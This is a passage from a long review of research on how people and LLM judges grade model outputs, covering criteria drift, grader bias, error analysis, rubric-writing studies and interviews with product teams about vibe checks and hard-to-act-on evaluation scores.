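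Other added criteria closely followed the answers. One answer opened by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, and an expert then wrote that answers should state "right away" whether a product is ideal. After reading answers with an encouraging tone, experts added criteria for encouragement. The criteria from experts, lay people and language models also became more alike in this step, often because they all described features of the same answers.

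Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or closer to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Their data can't settle the question. An expert who praises an early verdict may be copying the answer they read, or may have always wanted an early verdict without thinking to ask for it. The growing similarity doesn't settle it either, because everyone working on a prompt had read the same three answers, which could have taught them all something or misled them all.

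The study also had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking about the prompt without seeing any answers, so some of the later criteria might have occurred to people anyway. The instructions also invited them to add more. The researchers did not test whether either set of criteria led to better grading.

They advise experts to write criteria before seeing any output, so that the criteria express professional standards and not the features of a particular answer. They note that educators have long recommended writing a rubric before reading students' work for the same reason. If the budget allows, the experts should then review outputs slowly and note errors and omissions instead of giving quick grades. Lay people can contribute criteria later, during usability tests, because their job is to react to the product. This is a sensible precaution against bias, and it has little downside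 if grading only reveals or creates standards, because the experts can still add criteria when they review outputs.

### Graders impressed by length and references

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest examples of graders influenced by features that shouldn't have counted. Three members of the research team graded answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat in three rounds over several months, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. They scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and relevance in the first two rounds, and answered yes-or-no questions about errors in the third.

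The graders tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. When asked about passengers' rights after a bus delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386, but the longer answer was not proportionally better. Graders also mixed up the qualities they were scoring, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when their comment was about its depth. When an answer about a train journey contained no timetable, two graders complained about this, but one gave it the lowest score for relevance and the other a middling one. The third made no comment and gave it the highest score.

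Few people would write "has many links, whether or not they work" into a rubric. A grader who rewards this has probably made a mistake rather than discovered a standard, and would want to correct the grade if someone pointed it out. P2 and P8, by contrast, changed their proper-noun rule openly and could explain the new version. Some of the Portuguese graders' preferences were less clearly mistakes. These graders said they wanted more detail than the questions asked for, and a user may well want that too.

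Oliveira and colleagues also report that the graders relied more on surface features as the rounds went on. Almost everything else changed between rounds too, which weakens this as evidence of drift. The questions moved from real events to everyday problems and then to trick questions about things that didn't exist, and the researchers rewrote the grading form each time. The graders may have paid more attention to references in the second round because the team had to leave that part of the assessment out of the first, after a mistake in copying the citations into the graders' materials. All three graders also knew the study's purpose and reported being overloaded, so tiredness may explain some of their shortcuts.

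The study shows that bias can affect grades without the grader noticing, but not that grading made the bias worse or that such bias led the EvalGen participants to change their criteria.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies randomly varied which outputs people read, but an experiment could do so with the tweet task. Participants would first write criteria from the prompt alone. They would then answer questions about 20 borderline cases described in words, such as whether "Nike" is acceptable when the tweet says only "#Nike", and answer them again a few days later.

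The researchers would then randomly assign participants to three groups. One would grade a strong model's outputs, and another would grade a weak model's outputs for the same tweets. The third would spend the same amount of time reading only the tweets, to show how much people revise their criteria just because they have more time to think. All three groups would then revise their criteria, answer the questions again and grade the same new set of outputs.

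| If grading mainly... | Answers in the two rounds before grading | Results after grading |
|---|---|---|
| reveals standards | Mostly the same | Answers stay the same, and people write down rules they had left out |
| creates standards | Often different | Answers settle, but people in the same group settle on different ones |
| biases standards | Mostly the same | People who graded the weak model's outputs accept more errors than those who graded the strong model's |

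The questions could spoil the test, because being asked about "#Nike" might lead someone to form a view they didn't have. The researchers could check for this by asking only half of each group the questions before grading.

The experiment would need far more than nine people. Suppose 30 per cent of those who graded the strong model's outputs accept "most entities are proper nouns", compared with 50 per cent of those who graded the weak model's. A study would need a little over 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. Repeating the experiment with experts on a task they know well would also be useful, because their standards may be firmer than people's views about hashtags.

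### Reading outputs before writing criteria

Even without such an experiment, Shankar and Hamel Husain, who now teach a course on evaluating AI products, advise reading and annotating outputs before writing any criteria. They call this error analysis. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data.

The guide *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025, updated September 2026) describes the procedure. A person who knows the subject reads traces (records of what a user asked and what the system did) and writes free-form notes on what went wrong. In a long trace, the person usually notes only the first failure, since it may have caused the later ones. The person then groups the notes into types of failure and counts them. The team writes checks for the types found in its own product instead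 of starting from a ready-made list of qualities such as "helpfulness". Writing notes and then grouping them is a method from qualitative research, and Shankar and colleagues also used it to analyse their recordings of the EvalGen sessions.

The division of labour between people and models has changed. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, July 2025) describes a lesson in which a model suggested types of failure and a person then sorted every note by hand to check that the types fitted. ChatGPT had missed one type, failure to use a tool. In the 2026 version of the guide, the person first annotates at least 30 traces alone. An AI agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects what it finds. They continue until new traces stop revealing new types of failure, with a pool of roughly 100 traces as a guide.

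Reviewing the first 30 traces alone probably helps people form their own view before they see the agent's. They will still miss some failures, since a failure that affects one trace in 50 has only a 45 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of 30, and an 87 per cent chance in one of 100. Husain and Shankar recommend choosing a varied sample instead of a random one, which should improve the odds of including unusual requests.

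Husain also describes a tool that goes back through earlier records whenever the person identifies a new type of failure, as the careful teacher does with her first 29 exams. With such a tool, P8 would not have had to choose between grading consistently and grading honestly.

Error analysis works well if grading mainly reveals standards, but it gives little protection against bias, because the reader sees the model's habits before writing any criteria. It may also miss things that no output contains. When the dietitians had seen only the prompt, they wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about asking the patient follow-up questions, and they added or revised only 0.6 after reading the answers. Someone who starts from outputs that never ask questions may not think to require them.

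A team can combine the two approaches by writing a short list of criteria, then revising it after reading outputs and noting what prompted each change. The developer of the call summariser could start with "lists every promise", add her ruling on "we'll look into it" when that phrase comes up, and regrade the summaries she had already read. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a version for larger teams that starts with a rubric based on the product's documented requirements. A language model compares the rubric with experts' comments on actual outputs, keeps each criterion or strengthens its wording, and adds a new one only where the comments expose a gap.

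Revising criteria in response to outputs seems to make them more complete, but it can also add irrelevant ones. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tested whether a program could improve rubrics using experts' comments on documents. For research proposals, the revised rubric added criteria on structure, clarity and the use of earlier literature. Across the study, revised rubrics covered more of the criteria in a reference rubric, but in some of the six fields they also gained more criteria that didn't belong. Overall agreement with the reference rubric improved in four of the six fields.

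Spreadsheet tasks allow a stricter test, because a correct spreadsheet can serve as an answer key. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models write rubrics and then revise them after comparing several attempts at the same task. In an invented example, a user requests a column of totals. One attempt has formulas and another has the same numbers pasted in. A rubric that requires only correct totals passes both, and the rubric's writer may not think to require formulas until after comparing the two attempts.

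In the main result, the new rubrics passed 29.5 per cent of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the starting spreadsheet. Reading attempts can't explain much of this difference, because the new rubrics also came from a more detailed prompt and a sample solution. Revising them after a single attempt changed only 30 of 259 and did not improve the grading.

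Attempts from three different models were more useful. They led to revisions on 20 tasks where one attempt had raised no objection. AI reviewers checked 19 of these revisions and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. The reviewers also found that the answer key was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. One way a revision did harm was by accepting a mistake that all three models had made, as P2 and P8 may have done with the proper nouns.

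## Tests of language models used as judges, and of the people who rely on them

Once a team has a rubric, a person or a model has to apply it to every output. An LLM judge can grade thousands of summaries overnight, but its grades are also model outputs and may be wrong, and most teams that use one have no answer key to check them against.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

The prompt for a judge contains the output, usually the input that produced it, and one or more criteria. For the call summariser, it might read:

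> Here are a transcript of a customer call and a summary of it. The summary must list every promise made to the customer. "We'll look into it" counts as a promise. Quote each promise in the transcript, name any that the summary leaves out, and then answer PASS or FAIL.

If the summary mentions only a refund, the judge might reply: "The agent promised to refund the March charge and to look into the login problem. The summary leaves out the login problem. FAIL." Asking for reasons before the verdict often improves the verdict and gives the developer something to check, although the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

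The developer can also include a reference answer, such as an experienced account manager's summary of the same call. This makes missing facts easier to spot, but few teams have reference answers for more than a small sample.

This example uses direct scoring, in which the judge grades one output at a time, as pass/fail or on a scale. The alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. To rank four outputs, the software compares all six pairs and counts each output's wins. Ranking 100 outputs this way takes 4,950 comparisons, so full rankings soon become expensive.

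*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes an IBM tool that offers both methods. The judge model first writes a free-form assessment. The tool then selects the permitted answer that the model is most likely to give next, so the verdict is always one of the listed options. It also repeats the question with the options in a different order and, if the verdict changes, warns that their order affected the choice (positional bias).

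Direct scoring and pairwise comparison can give very different impressions of the same output. In one of the paper's examples, the judge graded four summaries of a news story about the auction of a dress from *Gone with the Wind*. One summary mostly copied the start of the article, and another stated that "the wind" had sold for $137,000. All four failed under direct scoring, but the copied summary won all three of its pairwise comparisons. The results are compatible, since the best of four summaries can still be bad, but a developer who saw only the ranking might have shipped the winner.

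### What practitioners wanted from a judge

Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight practitioners who had evaluated language models at work during the previous year. While thinking aloud, each used EvaluLLM, an earlier IBM prototype, to find the best model for writing news headlines. Participants described a good headline in an empty text box, and a language model judge compared the models' headlines in pairs. Participants could then pick the best headlines without seeing which model had written them, and the tool reported how often the judge agreed with their picks.

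Several participants found the empty text box too open-ended and wanted templates they could edit. Some filled it with step-by-step grading instructions, although the tool needed only the criteria. They also wanted a result for each criterion instead of one overall win rate because a headline, for example, can be accurate but dull.

These participants knew about the biases of LLM judges and wanted to see how the tool handled them. One noticed that the same model's output always seemed to come first and asked whether the tool shuffled the order. Others worried about using a model to judge its own headlines, because models tend to favour their own writing. Participants also wanted to see the exact prompt the judge received.

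One participant planned to refine the judge on a sample of outputs until it agreed well enough with human graders, and then "let it go wild" on the rest. This is a reasonable way to save money if the sample resembles the other outputs and agreement with those graders means the judge's grades are correct.

The later EvalAssist study had 15 participants, all IBM employees who had evaluated models before. They wrote criteria for three kinds of text: summaries of news articles, invitations to an office Christmas party that were meant to be inclusive, and a chatbot's answers about company policy. Each participant did each task once with direct scoring and once with pairwise comparison, and stopped when they were satisfied with their criteria. The judges were open models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now well out of date.

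Seven participants preferred direct scoring, four preferred pairwise comparison, and the other four said it depended on the task. Those who preferred direct scoring liked having a verdict on each output and more control over the standard. One pointed out that a ranking has a winner even when every output is bad. Pairwise comparison appealed to people who found it hard to say what makes a summary good but could tell which of two was better. One of the participants who said it depended on the task would use direct scoring to check compliance with a rule and pairwise comparison to find the single best answer. That division is sensible, so a developer deciding whether a prompt is ready for release usually needs direct scoring.

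Neither method helped with disagreements about what to measure. Some participants thought an inclusive invitation should mention Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, while others thought it shouldn't mention any particular culture. One checked that the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget. Even a judge that applied each criterion perfectly would give the same email opposite verdicts, so the company has to decide what it means by "inclusive" before it can measure the judge's accuracy.

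### What made people trust a judge

*EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested how the help of a judge affects people who write prompts. Twelve participants with prompting experience had 35 minutes for each of two tasks. They wrote prompts to explain a scientific idea to a young child and to suggest new angles on a news story. For one of the tasks, GPT-4 compared outputs from two prompts on the participant's own criteria, giving each output a score out of ten and an explanation. For the other, participants graded the outputs by hand.

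| Average per participant | With the judge | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Different outputs evaluated | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| Different prompts tried | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| Confidence in evaluating outputs (out of 7) | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Satisfaction with the final prompt (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The difference in satisfaction could easily be due to chance, but participants were clearly more confident about evaluating outputs when they had the judge, even though they rated their trust in it at only 4.9 out of 7. They checked some of its work, mainly where their prompt had lost, tied or improved. Several still suspected that the judge was more reliable than they were, because they had graded partly by feeling and hadn't read everything. The one participant who preferred working by hand said she had kept worrying about the judge's feedback instead of developing her own ideas.

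Kim and colleagues did not have anyone else grade the finished prompts, because an outsider might have valued different qualities. The study therefore shows that an LLM judge made people more confident and doubled the number of outputs they covered, but not that their prompts were better.

The researchers separately tested GPT-4's accuracy as a judge on 19 writing and role-play requests for which people had already said which of two replies they preferred. GPT-4's choices matched theirs 71 per cent of the time when it used criteria adapted to the request, 70 per cent when it judged overall quality, and 64 per cent when it used broad, general criteria. With the adapted criteria, agreement between GPT-4 and people was about as high as agreement among people, after allowing for chance.

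Two experienced graders then checked 194 of the judge's explanations. About 99 per cent described the outputs accurately, but 16 per cent brought in something outside the criterion, often the level of detail. A user who checks an explanation against the text may find every statement true and not notice that the verdict is based on the wrong quality.

In the EvalAssist study too, participants trusted a judge more when its explanations were coherent. They also trusted it more when its verdicts matched their own or when they already thought well of the model, and less when it seemed to apply standards other than theirs. Average trust did not differ reliably between the tasks or between the two methods.

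Some participants changed their own expected answers after reading the judge's explanations. One concluded that the judge had applied the participant's own criterion more accurately than the participant had. That conclusion may well be right, since people who read quickly miss things, but the agreement score is harder to interpret when participants revise their answers this way. Ashktorab and colleagues saw participants pursue agreement in three ways: rewriting the criteria, switching to another judge model and changing their own answers.

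Suppose the developer of the call summariser grades ten summaries and the judge agrees with her on six. She changes two of her grades after reading its explanations, then rewrites the criterion until a third disagreement disappears. Agreement has risen from 60 to 90 per cent, but the judge's verdict has changed on only one summary. Even that change may not carry over to other calls. EvalAssist's participants tended to make their criteria increasingly specific to the example in front of them, and one eventually required a good summary to give the price of Vivien Leigh's dress. The developer needs to grade new summaries before seeing the judge's verdicts to find out how good it is.

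None of these user studies compared people's trust with an independent measure of the judge's accuracy on the same outputs, so we don't know how well the two matched. People in these studies often trusted a judge because it agreed with them, which is a good reason only if they would have graded the outputs correctly themselves.

### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

The people who write prompts are often not experts in the subject of the outputs. Szymanski and colleagues recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), which preceded their study of staged criteria. For each of 25 questions from their own field, each specialist chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 and ten lay people per field compared the same pairs of answers.

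| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as a specialist, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as a specialist, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 predicted the specialists' choices only a little better than guessing, which would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The specialists disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, so no judge could have agreed with all of them.

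The written reasons show that GPT-4 often missed problems that the specialists noticed. One dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the reader which condition they probably had, based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to repeat details from the question or the answer as reasons for its choice. It also treated longer, more detailed answers as clearer, whereas specialists often preferred a short answer that a worried patient could follow. GPT-4 usually agreed with the specialists on other points, such as advising the reader to see a professional.

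Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 resembled lay readers because its training relied on lay people's preferences. Whatever the cause, a developer who is building a diet app but isn't a dietitian will probably find that the judge agrees with her most of the time, and she may trust it more for that reason. But she and the judge will both miss some of the errors that matter most.

The study used only 25 questions per field, so the exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-4's overall percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be if each were a share of 25 questions. In that case, telling the model to act as a specialist improved its result by one question in each field. The gap between lay people and specialists is larger and appears in both fields, so it is more convincing. GPT-4 is also old, and a current model may well know more about ketogenic diets and diabetes. The study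 can't show whether a current model would give that knowledge the same weight as a dietitian does.

### Does the judge follow the criterion?

A judge may agree with people for the wrong reasons, for example because it rewards detail and good answers happen to be detailed. One way to check is to change only what should decide the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians.

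In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers tested whether a judge model would reverse its verdict on an answer when the criteria were reversed. They took 1,000 conversations, each with an answer from Gemma and one from Llama, had Mistral-7B rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite, and checked the rewritten criteria by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict as expected for 16.8 per cent of Gemma's answers and 32.2 per cent of Llama's. The researchers didn't test a stronger judge.

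The breakdown of the results makes the judge's failure less clear-cut. The judge failed 824 of Gemma's 1,000 answers under both the original and the reversed criterion, and passed only eight under both. If the two criteria were exact opposites, one of the two verdicts must have been wrong in each of these cases. But if the original criterion requires an answer to recommend a blood test and the reversed one requires it to advise against one, an answer that never mentions blood tests should fail both. If some of the reversed criteria were like this, the low percentages are partly due to incomplete answers, and the judge is more accurate than they indicate.

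A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in 186 of 493 pairs (37.7 per cent). It got both wrong in 88, passed both in 107 and failed both in 112. Overall, it correctly judged 59 per cent of the good answers and 60 per cent of the bad ones. That is a poor result, even if a few of Mistral's answers did not meet or violate the criterion as intended.

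The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion, without seeing the answer. It was right about 80 to 88 per cent of the time when passes and fails counted equally, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They warn that the wording of a criterion influences the verdict. It may, but a perfect judge could produce a similar result, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A teacher who sees only the exam questions can similarly predict which ones most students will get wrong.

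Bagaria and colleagues write that their findings are not due to model capacity, but they can't show that because they tested only one small judge from 2024. The experiments are good evidence against using that model as a medical judge without further checks, but weak evidence about the judges a well-funded team would use now.

Larger judges do have trouble with rubrics, though. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges' scores agreed with human scores, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the judges simply read an essay rubric and gave a score, GPT-4o reached 0.44, the smaller GPT-4o-mini 0.46, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model 0.20.

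Hong and colleagues then used a stricter procedure, called RULERS, with the same models:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the software reuses that checklist unchanged for every essay.
2. The judge marks each item absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the essay, which the software checks where it can.
3. A statistical formula, fitted to 200 essays that people have already scored, converts the marks into a score on the human scale.

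Agreement rose to 0.71 for both GPT-4o models and 0.68 for the small Llama. The last step matters because a judge can rank essays sensibly and still be stricter or more lenient than human graders, but Hong and colleagues report that this step doesn't explain the whole gain. Results for summaries were weaker. GPT-4o improved from 0.17 to 0.42, and another checklist method did better than RULERS with the Llama judges. The essay result also required 200 human scores, which many teams don't have.

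### Rubrics written by people and by models

These experiments started from human-written rubrics, but many teams save time by having a model write the rubric as well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by 27 per cent on average.

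The figure appears to come from *RubricBench* (2026), which tests whether a judge model picks the answer that people preferred. In one condition, the model writes its own rubric before judging, and in another it receives a human-written one. The judge is the same in both, so the difference in accuracy shows how much it loses by relying on its own criteria. Giving the model more computing time to think did not close the gap.

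The 27 per cent gain may not hold elsewhere, because the 1,147 pairs of answers in the test are deliberately hard and *RubricBench* treats the result with human rubrics as an upper bound on what rubrics can do. The survey's wording also leaves unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If a judge is right 55 per cent of the time, a gain of 27 percentage points would take it to 82 per cent, but a relative gain of 27 per cent would take it to about 70 per cent.

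According to Chen and colleagues, model-written rubrics give too much weight to visible features such as format and length, and too little to things people take for granted, such as whether the advice is safe or possible to follow. A model-written rubric for the call summariser might require five well-organised sentences but not forbid invented promises.

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on a test for judges from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports a smaller loss for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy on another test fell from 57.0 to 50.6 per cent when it used its own rubrics. One likely reason is that judges usually apply every item to every case, even where an item hardly matters. Kim and colleagues saw a related problem in EvalLM, which gave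 all criteria equal weight even though avoiding a wrong medical diagnosis matters more than being easy to read.

The survey also cites a mathematical proof that, for any fixed list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that the list doesn't predict at all. This is a reason not to reuse one general rubric for very different products, but it matters less for a list written for one product. Criteria written for call summaries won't help judge poems, but the developer only needs them to work for call summaries.

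People may not notice when a model's rubric is poor. EvalGen's users, for example, liked the criteria GPT-4 suggested until they began grading. Because a criterion can sound right and still lead to bad verdicts, it is safer for a person to choose the criteria and use the model for suggestions. In expert fields, that person should be a specialist.

### When a judge is worth using

The best argument for LLM judges is that without them, developers would often do hardly any evaluation. The study of dietitians and psychologists paid each specialist $75 for 25 comparisons, so 1,000 comparisons would cost $3,000. An engineer in Parnin's study put the cost of an automatic test at one or two cents in 2023, so 1,000 tests would cost $10 to $20. Developers can afford to run an LLM judge after every edit, but they wouldn't ask specialists to review outputs that often.

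Judges also don't get tired or change their standards halfway through a batch, as human graders do, but they aren't perfectly consistent. Positional bias appeared in 35 per cent of the evaluations that EvalAssist's participants ran. Repeating each test with the order reversed reveals this kind of inconsistency, though it doubles the number of evaluations. It won't reveal a judge that consistently rewards the wrong thing.

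Most of the failures described so far involve models that nobody would now choose as a judge. More recently, *InterviewPlayground* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade how well AI systems conduct research interviews. Three people with experience in qualitative research rated 100 interview excerpts on qualities such as coherence and whether the questions were leading. They agreed moderately with each other, and the model agreed about as well with the median of their ratings.

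This is encouraging, because grading an interview requires judgement and can't be done by matching words. But the comparison makes the judge look a little better than it is, since the middle of three ratings is steadier than any one person's rating and so easier to match. And if the experts agree only moderately with each other, a judge can match their level of agreement and still give many verdicts that one of them would reject.

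Newer judges also still make many mistakes on hard cases. In *Beyond Rubrics*, DeepSeek's V4 Flash chose the best answer 90 per cent of the time on an older test for judges but only 68 per cent on its harder successor. It is a fast, inexpensive model, so the strongest current models probably do better.

Better models will probably solve much of the problem with simple criteria. A current model should rarely miss a promise that is plainly in a transcript, and it is much less likely than Qwen2.5-7B to pass an answer that clearly breaks a rule. But the company still has to decide whether an invitation should mention Christmas, and a developer without medical training who agrees with the model about a diet plan still can't tell whether they are both right.

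Szymanski and colleagues recommend using judges to eliminate the worst models and leaving specialists to compare the rest. This saves the specialists time, but a judge that scores long answers higher could eliminate a model with concise answers that the psychologists would have chosen. Asking specialists to review a few of the rejected answers would help catch such mistakes.

A developer can also test her judge without a full answer key by adapting the second experiment of Bagaria and colleagues. She could take 20 summaries that she has checked against their transcripts, delete one promise from each, and run the judge on both versions. She knows what the verdicts should be because she made the errors. The 40 calls would cost less than a dollar at the 2023 price. If the judge misses six of the 20 deletions, she shouldn't rely on it to find omitted promises. If it catches all 20, she still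 doesn't know how it handles errors she didn't think to plant, such as a summary that turns "we may be able to refund you" into a promise.

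## Interviews with product teams about checking outputs

Only three of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had a language model grade their product's outputs. The other 16 relied mainly on their own reading, on users and on experts, so they had no LLM judge to test with planted errors. The researchers did not give the practitioners a prototype to try, so these accounts describe checking as it happens in ordinary product work.

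The interviews were held by video between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each. Six participants worked in research, four in design, four in software engineering, three in data science and two in marketing. Their products included a clinical speech system, voice interfaces for cars, legal document analysis and a creative writing assistant. Some worked in firms of fewer than five people and others in Fortune 500 companies. Most built on models from outside suppliers, which they could steer with prompts but not retrain. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, social media and conferences, so teams that have given up on evaluation are probably missing.

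### Ten practices in three groups

The thematic analysis identified ten practices. Four are ways of running an evaluation: user feedback (described by 17 participants), expert review (15), automated tests (13) and informal vibe checks (12).

Participants were often dissatisfied with the easier methods. Thumbs up or down ratings are easy to collect, but a researcher working on legal documents found them of little use because a legal answer can be wrong in several specific ways and the rating doesn't show which. Some teams added a menu of likely complaints. Others repeatedly consulted the same experts. At a retail company, interior designers scored the system's accuracy on a small website that an intern had built. Several participants used public leaderboards to shortlist models, but nobody ran a full benchmark suite on a finished product, and one participant called such benchmarks "bordering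 on useless" for his purposes.

Three more practices concern how teams design evaluations: choosing what to assess, choosing a measure and turning one-off checks into something reusable. Fourteen participants described narrowing a vague aim, as when "useful" became "saves money or improves quality". A data scientist in content moderation reported an F1 score because colleagues could follow a single number even if they didn't know what F1 was. But the score doesn't show whether the system is missing harmful posts or flagging harmless ones, which call for opposite corrections.

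The last three practices are organisational: getting colleagues to agree on what they are evaluating, keeping records, and arguing for time and money. One researcher at a large software company called a meeting because designers, product managers and engineers meant different things by quality. They settled on groundedness, which is whether the customer's documents support an answer. Product managers could understand it, and she said it was the option people "were rejecting the least". Her team later had to decide what to do with the groundedness score.

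### What people do in a vibe check

Participants called vibe checks "irreplaceable" and a "first line of evaluation", but most struggled to describe them, and spoke of a gut feeling or entirely subjective judgements. Van der Maden and colleagues count only three people who could explain somewhat clearly what they did, though that count depends on how much detail the researchers expected. A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement also gave a fairly concrete account. He tried a few prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated a larger batch of outputs with different models, prompts and temperatures, and put the results in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

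People also used vibe checks for different purposes. One data scientist showed his team an imperfect prototype so that they would see its errors and start thinking about safeguards. He wasn't trying to measure the product's quality, so his check shouldn't be criticised as a poor measurement.

The designer of the creative writing assistant scored replies in what she called a "gigantic spreadsheet", where she ran the same kind of prompt for different characters. For each reply, she asked whether it sounded like a real person when spoken aloud and whether it sounded like the character she could hear in her head. She then gave it a mark, apparently out of ten, and compared the marks to see which prompt was doing best.

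The designer's spreadsheet avoids several problems with reading one reply and moving on. She tests each prompt on a similar set of characters, an early favourite can't win just because she remembers it best, and she can go back to any score. But the spreadsheet doesn't record her standard for scoring. A colleague who opened it would see that one line of dialogue scored eight and another five, but not what the second lacked. The designer described the process as structured but the result as still "based on vibes". She could have checked how consistent her scores were by hiding them and scoring some of the replies again a week later. Even perfectly consistent scores wouldn't show that readers hear the character as she does.

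A researcher at a small educational company also tried to write down the standard. Whenever he liked or disliked an output, he asked why and added the answer to a list of "quality markers". He then gave the list to a language model as criteria for judging outputs. He found its numerical scores less useful than specific examples of where an output was strong or weak, and he made the final decision himself.

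Suppose he dislikes a maths story because the hero stops in the middle of a chase to add fractions for no reason. "The hero needs the answer in order to continue" is a much better marker than "The story is boring", because a colleague or a judge could apply it to a story neither has seen. But it doesn't specify how much the marker matters. If one story meets it but has a dull ending, and another breaks it but makes children laugh, the list of markers doesn't determine which to publish. His final decision depends on how much weight he gives each marker, and probably on some markers he hasn't noticed yet.

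Someone could test how much of his judgement the list captures by giving it to a colleague, having both grade 50 new stories separately, and checking where they disagree. The interviews include no such test. They show that a practitioner can put part of a tacit judgement into words, but not whether someone else using those words would reach the same verdict.

### "Patronizing", and a score of 0.5

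Seventeen of the 19 participants described some form of the results-actionability gap, the difficulty of knowing what to change once the results are in.

One very small team had a chatbot that supports people in training. A young Black woman who tried it said it seemed really patronizing. The team hadn't found it patronizing, but they accepted that she did and that they should do something about it.

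Her comment doesn't identify the fault. She might have meant the praise for easy steps, the explanations of things she already knew, or the cheerful tone. If the prompt includes an instruction to be encouraging, the team could delete it. If the chatbot never asks what the user knows, they would have to change the conversation. Many chatbots also search a collection of documents and paste the most relevant passages into the prompt, a step called retrieval. If those passages come from a beginners' manual, the chatbot may be copying their tone. The model may also talk down to people under almost any prompt, in which case the team might need another model.

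The team could narrow this down by asking the tester which sentences annoyed her, but an unwanted explanation could still come from the prompt, the passages or the model. The team would also have to check that the new version still gave other users the explanations they needed.

A numeric score can be just as hard to act on. The team that had settled on groundedness wondered what it would do with a score of 0.5. If the score is the share of answers that the documents support, half the answers contain something the documents don't support, for which there are at least five possible reasons.

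| Why answers lack support | What to change | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the wrong passages | Retrieval step | Paste in the right passages by hand and ask again |
| The instructions allow outside knowledge | Prompt | Keep the passages and tighten the instruction |
| The model adds facts despite a clear instruction | Model | Give another model the same prompt and passages |
| The documents don't contain the answer | Documents, or the rule for declining to answer | Ask someone who knows the documents |
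| The judge rejects accurate paraphrases | Measurement | Have a person regrade a sample |

On a simple product, a developer could work through these checks in a day or two. It gets harder when the causes combine. A data scientist at a large company said he discovered that the fault lay in "the combination of these six things" rather than in the model, and his team then had to develop a separate set of tests to find the root cause. If six components have three settings each, there are 729 possible combinations. Changing one component at a time from a starting version takes only 13 runs, but it can miss a fault that appears only when two particular settings are used together.

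Coding agents can now run such comparisons with little supervision, so the labour is a smaller obstacle than it was in early 2025, but the comparisons still require a meaningful score.

The groundedness team also had trouble deciding how to act on a bad score. When the researcher asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends. Nobody answered when she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores. Her team had set no threshold for action, and knowing that the retrieval step was at fault would not have given them one. In other companies, people found problems too late. The data scientist with the six components also described colleagues who heard about faults shortly before a launch and decided to release anyway and "deal with it later".

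The 17 therefore include people who couldn't find a cause, people whose teams hadn't agreed on a response, and people whose colleagues didn't want to respond. Better diagnostic tools would help only the first group, and van der Maden and colleagues don't say how many of the 17 were in it.

Parts of the gap they call novel are older, though their name for it is useful. Their paper cites research from 2019 on machine-learning products whose entangled components made failures hard to trace. An engineer in the Microsoft study by Nahar and colleagues also complained that his team didn't know what was going wrong or how to fix it, and blamed the lack of a data scientist.

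### Three remedies and the evidence for them

Van der Maden and colleagues propose three ways to close the gap. The first is to plan the evaluation while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would notice, and what it could adjust. They model this on a participant who used system-theoretic process analysis, a safety engineering method. He listed the things that must not happen, worked out the hazards that could lead to them, turned these into requirements, and tied every test to a requirement. He said when a test fails, the team knows which requirement wasn't met and can intervene immediately.

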